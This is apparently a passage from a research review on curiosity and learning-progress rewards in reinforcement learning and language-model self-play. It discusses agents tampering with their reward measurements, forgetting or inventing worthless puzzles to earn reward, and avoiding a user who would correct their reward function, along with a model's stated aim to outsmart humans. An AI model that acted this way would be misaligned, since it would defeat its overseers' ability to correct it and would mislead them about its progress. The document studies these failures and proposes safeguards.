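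Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that the first version of the knowledge seeker eventually explores optimally, given suitable assumptions about how far ahead it plans. But he designed it for deterministic worlds, and he says in the interview that in stochastic ones it could suffer from the noisy-TV problem.

Orseau and colleagues (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding information about the laws of the environment. They prove that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. Such an agent should also lose interest in shuffling a drawer once it knows how shuffling works, because where a spoon lands is then random and provides no evidence about the laws.

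An ideal seeker of knowledge should be indifferent to Yudkowsky's device for a different reason. With unlimited computing power, it could work out the key from the encrypted string, so it would learn nothing when the device revealed the key. An agent with limited computing power lacks this protection, and could even conveniently run the device inside a delusion box, using the flicker of a camera image as the source of the random key. So the theory shows that an ideal seeker of knowledge resists self-deception, but not that a real robot approximating one would.

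### Tampering with the measurement

A reward for learning progress depends on at least a test, a record of earlier errors and a program that subtracts the current error from an earlier one. If an agent's error was 8 and is still 8, it has made no progress, but it would receive a reward of 72 if it changed the recorded earlier error to 80.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. Changing the subtraction program would be the first kind, and putting a blank picture in front of the test camera would be the second. They ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and would get more reward by doing so.

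The paper's main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent walks past the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each type of object between −1 and +1. The best strategy for a standard reinforcement learner is to set both rewards to +1 and push both types into the goal area.

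One possible remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function instead of its future one. It then gains nothing by changing the future function to give more reward. But if the agent foresees that a corrected reward function would change its behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the tiles. The user corrects its reward function in passing, and it then collects diamonds.

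Everitt and colleagues prove that this last agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, under two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. Learning progress violates the second assumption, because it depends on how the agent's model has changed.

To deal with false information, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from what the agent believes about the world, an idea they credit to Bill Hibbard, and having the agent judge future beliefs by its current predictive model. The agent then has no reason to corrupt that model. But a model that stays the same makes no learning progress, so a robot rewarded for learning progress would expect zero reward from every plan it judged this way. Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic rewards to future work.

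A designer could still use part of the approach and have the robot judge its plans by its current test and scoring rule, while allowing for changes in its model. Swapping the test for an easier one would then bring no reward, because the robot would judge the swap by the test it has now. But the robot could still gain from shuffling drawers if the test included their contents.

Other proposals also rely on the agent's beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends Hibbard's idea. It accepts that the idea requires an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent treat reward as evidence about what it should value. They restrict its actions to remove the incentive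 to seize control of the reward signal, without listing forbidden actions. Neither proposal would stop a robot from shuffling drawers, because the robot would be correct in believing that it had learned something.

### Has any trained agent done this?

No published experiment appears to show a trained agent forgetting things, building puzzles or altering measurements to earn a reward for learning progress. The closest cases involve other rewards, or no strategy by the agent.

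Bhaskara and Wang's agent comes closest to gaining reward by forgetting. It kept earning reward for fitting random pixels it had just seen. Its adjustments largely undid one another, but the rewards didn't cancel, because the test changed with every observation. The agent didn't arrange this, since the pixels were random anyway, but its reward had the same accounting error.

Metoyer's agents interfered with what determined their reward by resetting their own simulated needs instead of solving their task, but that reward was not based on learning. Some language-model systems that generate their own practice tasks have also gamed the reward they received for making those tasks learnable.

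The lack of direct evidence that agents manufacture their own learning progress is weak reassurance, because researchers have rarely given curious agents the opportunity to do so. Most of these agents run in games or simulated mazes where they can't build anything, edit their memory or reach the program that calculates their reward.

The forgetting strategy would be easy to test. Researchers could give agents a button that erases part of their predictive model, and train separate groups on signed progress, progress with losses ignored, and absolute progress. All the groups would take the same fixed test after every step. The group trained on signed progress should learn to leave the button alone, and the other two should learn to press it whenever they run out of things to learn. If those two didn't learn to press it, the most likely reason would be that the reward for relearning arrives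 too long after the button press for the agents to connect them.

### Repairs and their costs

A designer can make manufactured progress less profitable in several ways.

| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on a fixed test that the agent can't choose | Profit from forgetting, and from puzzles unrelated to the test | The designer must decide in advance what is worth knowing |
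| A cap on the reward per step | Enormous rewards from a single puzzle | A great discovery earns no more than a modest one |
| A cap on the lifetime total | Endless profit of any kind | The agent may use up its allowance on trivial puzzles |
| A reward that ends on a fixed date | Manufacturing for reward after that date | The agent gets no reward for learning about later changes |

Of these, the fixed test works best against forgetting and puzzles. Since error can't fall below zero, a robot that starts with an error of 8 can never earn more than 8 in total, however many drawers it shuffles. For the same reason, the reward runs out. This conflicts with the aim of open-ended learning as Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe it, in which a system keeps inventing problems for itself without people filtering its data or planning its curriculum. Such a system must be free to make its own puzzles, so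 it can also make worthless ones.

The designer needn't write the whole test by hand. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that follow the reward function they would have had if a fixed, safe policy had been acting in their place. Similarly, a second robot with a simple fixed routine could photograph the house each week, and the first robot's reward would depend on predicting those photographs. The test would then keep up with changes in the house, though it would miss any room that the second robot never enters. The first robot must not be able to influence the photographs, for example by moving things in front of the camera, and the designer would still need to protect the stored results from tampering.

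A per-step cap is less effective than it seems. If the cap is 1,000 bits, the agent earns 1,000 bits at a time from the encryption device instead of 999,700, so it does better to build a smaller device and run it more often.

Another repair changes the formula so that, in the long run, the curiosity reward can't alter which behaviour is best. In the fixed-test example, the reward at each step becomes $E_{t-1}-\gamma E_t$. The discounted rewards then add up to $E_0$ whatever the robot does, so forgetting or puzzles can't increase the total. The reward can still guide learning by giving the robot early feedback, but a robot with no other reward would have no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

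*BAMDP Shaping* extends this method to rewards that depend on what the agent knows. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell prove that when training teaches an agent how to learn, such rewards can't lead it to settle on behaviour that sacrifices its real task. For ordinary reinforcement learning, their proof requires a measure of knowledge that never decreases and has an upper limit. A test score doesn't qualify, because it drops when the robot forgets, but the best score so far does. If the best score is used, the robot earns nothing for recovering a lost skill. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to convert existing curiosity rewards into a similar form, using the curiosity reward that the agent still expects to earn. A more general version works only for tasks that end.

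These repairs all change the reward, so they may come too late for an agent that has already acquired a drive. A drive to seek the moment when something confusing starts to make sense may not include any penalty for forgetting, so a robot with this drive might keep shuffling drawers after its owner corrects the reward.

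## What does this predict for language-model agents?

Some researchers train language models to invent problems that they can learn from, much like a robot that shuffles a drawer to relearn it. Others use learning progress to decide which goals a model should practise, or add a curiosity bonus when they train a model to reason. The published systems are mostly small research models. Companies rarely disclose every reward they use, so it is unclear whether the best-known chatbots were trained in any of these ways.

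### Models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to write programming problems and to solve them. For one type of problem, the training works like this:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems, then writes a new program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it works and gives the same output both times, that output becomes the correct answer.
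3. The same model, now acting as the solver, tries several times to predict the output.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct prediction.
5. The problem-writer earns a reward that depends on $s$, the share of attempts that succeeded.
6. Both rewards adjust the same set of weights.

The problem-writer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

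Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the model's learning progress, but their formula uses difficulty as a stand-in and never compares the solver before and after training. Suppose the solver gets one problem right once in eight attempts, both before and after training on it. It gets another right four times in eight before training and every time after. The problem-writer earns 0.875 for the first and 0.5 for the second, although the solver improved only on the second. The formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver almost always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult problems earn the most.

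A reward like this is also vulnerable to a version of the noisy-television problem. Running each program twice catches many random programs, though one that prints 0 or 1 at random will pass half the time. The check doesn't catch a program that prints the last bit of a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that no shortcut to the result is known. A solver that can't carry out the long calculation will guess correctly half the time and never improve, so the problem-writer could earn about 0.5 for such problems indefinitely. This is inferred from the formula rather than observed in an experiment.

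The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests, without using any problems written by people. The model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on such problems. But the reward for writing learnable problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained a related model only to solve problems, and prompted it to write them, its overall average was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Variety may matter more, since the model's mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1 when it had no earlier problems to read and differ from.

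One version, based on a Llama model, occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues recommend oversight for this reason, but they don't trace the remark to the reward for writing problems, and it isn't evidence about curiosity.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Python can check a programming problem, but many mathematics problems have no such checker. A system called R-Zero, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes it, takes the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If $p$ is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the problem-writer earns

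$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is highest when exactly half the attempts agree. For example, if five attempts out of ten give 12, three give 15 and two give 20, the problem earns the maximum reward of 1 and the solver trains towards 12. If the true answer is 15, the solver has just practised a mistake. The formula therefore favours problems on which the vote is fairly unreliable. A problem on which nine attempts in ten agree earns only 0.2.

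*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* criticises this formula for a different reason. When the goal is to teach a model to use tools, the solver's uncertainty shows that it is confused, but not that a tool would help or that practising the problem would improve its tool use.

Designers also add safeguards against worthless problems. R-Zero penalises repetition, according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026). In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the problem-writer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, and a penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps the problem-writer from producing meaningless text. These safeguards show which failures designers expect, but not how often those failures would happen without them.

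Newer systems use measures meant to track real progress more closely. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the problem-writer according to where its problems move the solver, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement among several solvers. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a system looks for data that would improve a model among all the data that a computer program could generate. The model's predictions on natural data, which neither it nor the generator had trained on, improved steadily with more computing power. So a system can learn something about the world from data it generates itself, and an outside test can show whether it has.

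### Choosing goals by learning progress

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) measured progress more directly. Their agent is a small language model in a text game called Little-Zoo, where it can pick things up, grow plants with water, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. The training set had 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water.

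One copy of the model plays the game, and another learns to predict the player's chance of success at each goal. The system compares these predictions with those of older versions of the predictor and picks goals in proportion to the difference, ignoring the sign. Say the predicted success has risen from 20% to 50% for growing a plant, fallen from 10% to zero for growing a lion, and stayed at 95% for picking up a cup. The three goals score 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the system picks the plant three times as often as the lion. It also picks some goals at random, and their share falls from 100% to 20% during training.

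This comes much closer to learning progress than a difficulty reward does. An impossible goal scores about zero, because the player never gets better at it. The main risk is that the predictor's estimate can change for reasons unrelated to the player's ability. If a mistaken estimate of 60% success at a goal is corrected to 20%, the goal scores 0.4 even though the player hasn't improved.

After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN had reached at least 90% success in every category of possible goal. No other method did this without human help, though one that used groups of goals defined by experts learned faster. MAGELLAN predicted success at goals it hadn't seen with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method that used expert-defined groups and 0.53 for one that tracked each goal separately.

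However, the player's reward is 1 for reaching a goal, not its learning progress, and a formula outside the player picks the goals. If someone removed the formula, nothing in the player's training would make it prefer goals at which it was improving, as with the robot that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built. Absolute Zero is more likely to leave a lasting disposition, because the reward for writing problems changes the weights of the model that people would later use. Even so, the model might learn only how to write suitable problems on request, without wanting to work on them.

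### Bonuses for surprising answers

The word "curiosity" appears most often in work on training models to reason, where it usually has yet another meaning. In *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, a model answers a question and earns the usual reward if it is correct. The training program then calculates how unlikely the model found its own answer and adds a bonus for unlikely ones. The program caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the usual reward so that the bonus doesn't dominate. If the usual reward for a correct answer is 1 and the cap is a quarter of that, an ordinary correct answer earns a total of slightly over 1 and a very unusual one earns 1.25.

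Perplexity measures how unlikely an answer was under the model. It is 1.11 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, and 2 if it gave each word a probability of 0.5. The bonus encourages the model to try different lines of reasoning, which can help it find better ones. But a model can also earn the bonus without learning anything, by phrasing a familiar argument strangely. *ExTra* (2026) describes the other half of the method as rewarding novelty using several estimates of how good an answer is, which makes it more like the rewards for disagreement between models.

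Other researchers have had to control similar bonuses. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus given too freely would encourage aimless exploration. For mathematics problems solved without tools, it also gives no bonus for Python code, which it treats as noise. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds its bonus only after calculating how good each answer is compared with the others, so that the bonus doesn't distort the comparison.

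In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling any of this curiosity. Their co-author Schmidhuber developed the theory of fun that started much of this work. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to it, improve those predictions, choose actions that should improve them further, and keep what it has learned. A bonus for unusual answers depends only on the model's own output.

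Some existing systems come close. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how a text environment works, and acts to improve them. It was tested with several curiosity rewards, and learning progress did worse than plain prediction error because it was hard to estimate. Language models can learn within a conversation, so one way to estimate their progress is to compare their errors before and after they read something. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that, in general, no reward built from those errors measures progress without bias when actions change the environment, so part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Such rewards do work for simpler problems, such as choosing which examples to label.

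### Do language models avoid boring work?

A model could act bored or curious without having had any of this training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetising words or converting numbers to Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. For the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine that always reason before answering, the difference correlated at 0.83 with a general measure of capability.

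This looks like boredom, but it could also be caution, since alphabetising, unlike metaphors, has right and wrong answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing 80 items without a mistake and a 20% chance of completing 160. A model trained to avoid mistakes would therefore have a reason to choose the shorter list. The trend with capability is some evidence against this explanation, because more capable models should make fewer mistakes, though they may also be better at foreseeing them.

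The experiment also measured a choice made before the work began, so it doesn't show that models tire of a task as they repeat it, or that they prefer tasks at which they are improving.

Wang and colleagues told the models to write whatever they liked, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common subjects. With access to a computer and the web, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that led to the kind of writing they produced when free to choose. A model seeking to learn would have little reason to prefer the kind of text it already produces most readily.

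### Staying with one potion

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing learning progress. It uses a game from an earlier study that had linked people's choices of goal to their learning progress. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions to brew, guesses the ingredients and their order, and finds out whether the guess worked. A surprise test on all six potions follows. The models played a text version in which they could see their earlier choices. One of them was Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

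| Player | Chose the same potion again | Success while choosing freely | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (175) | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. A player who knows one recipe out of six scores about 17% on the test, so GPT-5 had learned little else. An agent seeking learning progress would have moved on as soon as it had mastered the recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from this even more clearly. It kept choosing the first potion on the list and almost never brewed it successfully, so it had neither success nor progress to keep it there. When Molinaro and colleagues changed the potions to acrobatic moves, its success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated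 its previous goal 96% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like an agent that seeks learning progress. It learned all six recipes and switched between potions about as often as people did. But a player that expects a test would do the same. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini switched potions more often, while GPT-5 became even more repetitive. These models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models may do better. A later version, GPT-5.4, also differed from people when it played the original game on a screen.

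Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what agents do when they find something that should interest them. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, one command was documented as returning the complete solution to a task. Agents saw this documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. On a set of command-line tasks, they found a planted solution in about 80% of attempts and used it in 37–50%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about their environment, but some agents may have avoided the command because they recognised it as cheating. A better test would use a surprise that is useful and clearly legitimate, such as a faster tool.

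### Imitation and character training

The evidence for boredom is therefore mixed, and the evidence for a drive to learn is weak. The preferences that models do show have simpler explanations than a drive. People have written a lot about how dull it is to sort lists, so a model trained to predict that text could avoid such work without tracking its own progress.

Developers also train models to behave like a particular kind of assistant, and may want that assistant to sound curious. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that reflective and exploratory questions from a model can encourage people to stay curious, so a model might ask such questions because they engage its users. The paper measures only the curiosity that models express in conversation. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's description of its motivation may not predict what it does,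 so the model's own reports don't settle why it asks such questions either.

Wang and colleagues argue that deliberate training can't easily explain tedium aversion, since companies want models that will do tedious work. This is a good argument against character training as the cause, but not against imitation of human text. To test for imitation, researchers would need to compare each model with its base model, the version trained only to predict text, but Wang and colleagues had no access to these.

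According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on several Claude models describe which tasks the models choose, and relate the choices to how helpful, harmless, difficult or urgent a task is and how much agency it allows. None of these is a measure of how much the model could learn from the task. To show that a model has something like boredom, researchers would have to find an internal state that follows the model's own lack of progress and changes what it does next. A resemblance to boredom wouldn't be enough, because a model needs to represent boredom to write about a bored character. Evidence that the state tracks progress and changes behavior would still leave open whether the model feels anything.

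### Steering by valence

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, propose building something like valence into AI agents on purpose. Taxis is movement towards or away from something, as when a worm crawls towards food. They suggest that valence began as the signal that guides this movement:

$$r = \nabla \log \gamma(z) \cdot v$$

Here $\gamma(z)$ is the concentration of something good at position $z$, and $v$ is the animal's velocity. The formula gives the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes as the animal moves. If a worm crawls from a concentration of 1 to 2 and then to 4, the signal adds up to 0.69 over each step. The signal is negative if the worm turns back and zero if it crawls sideways. Sennesh and Ramstead think that brains later used the same kind of signal for the state of the body, so that an animal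 navigates towards being fed or warm as it would towards a place.

They offer this as a way to make AI systems share human values. People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their values, so an observer can't work out the values from behaviour alone. For example, someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike its food or think it is closed. A model of how feelings arise from the body would narrow down the possible explanations.

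So far, the support comes mainly from the worm *C. elegans*, some of whose sensory neurons respond to relative changes in concentration. Sennesh and Ramstead chose it partly because it doesn't learn to connect events over time, which makes its behaviour easier to interpret but also very unlike a person's. They describe how to build a simulated agent but did not build or test one. The argument also has a gap, because an AI could represent people's feelings accurately without being guided by a similar signal itself, just as a doctor can judge a patient's pain without sharing it.

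The signal has the same form as Joffily and Coricelli's valence, except that distance from what the body needs replaces free energy. An agent that followed it would approach whatever it needed and stop once it had it. It would have no particular drive to learn, so the predictions about distraction and boredom wouldn't apply.

### How to tell a drive from imitation

Suppose a coding agent has to rename a variable in 300 files, and after the first 20 it starts to investigate an odd piece of code elsewhere. A drive for learning progress would explain this, since the agent has nothing more to learn from renaming. But the agent might also be imitating the bored programmers described in its training data. The two explanations make different predictions only when what people find interesting differs from what the agent can still learn.

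Sorting words by an invented alphabet would be a good test. Most people would find it tedious, but a model that gets feedback can keep improving until it has worked out the order of the letters. Researchers could let the model try this and some other tasks, then choose freely among them. One of the others could be a mystery story that sounds intriguing but that the model could never get better at, because a cryptographic hash decides the answer to every yes-or-no question.

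| What guides the model | Sorting, while it is improving | Sorting, once mastered | The unsolvable mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own learning progress | Chooses it | Leaves it | Leaves it after some attempts |
| Medium difficulty | Chooses it when it is right about half the time | Leaves it | Keeps choosing it |
| Imitation of human tastes | Avoids it | Avoids it | Chooses it, at least at first |

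A model that imitates people might also act bored because the conversation shows that it has already done a lot of sorting. To rule this out, researchers could train two copies of the model on different invented alphabets, then offer each copy both alphabets in a new conversation that contains no record of the training. Copies that imitate human tastes should make the same choices as each other. Copies that seek learning progress should each choose the alphabet they weren't trained on, once they have had a few attempts at both, while copies that prefer what is familiar should choose the one they were trained on.

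Amayuelas and colleagues suggest further tests. Before acting, the agent should predict what will happen, so that researchers can check whether its predictions improve. When two actions are equally useful for its task, it should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose this preference when researchers disable the signal that produces it. A lasting drive should persist after the training reward ends, but not after researchers disable whatever signal has replaced that reward inside the trained agent.

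Researchers could also compare two models that Zhao and colleagues trained for Absolute Zero, one both to write and to solve problems and the other only to solve them. They could give both a free choice of tasks, without asking either to write problems. If only the first model seeks out tasks it can sometimes solve, the reward for writing problems probably gave it that preference. The unsolvable mystery would then show whether the model prefers learning or only medium difficulty. Medium difficulty seems more likely, since the reward measured difficulty.
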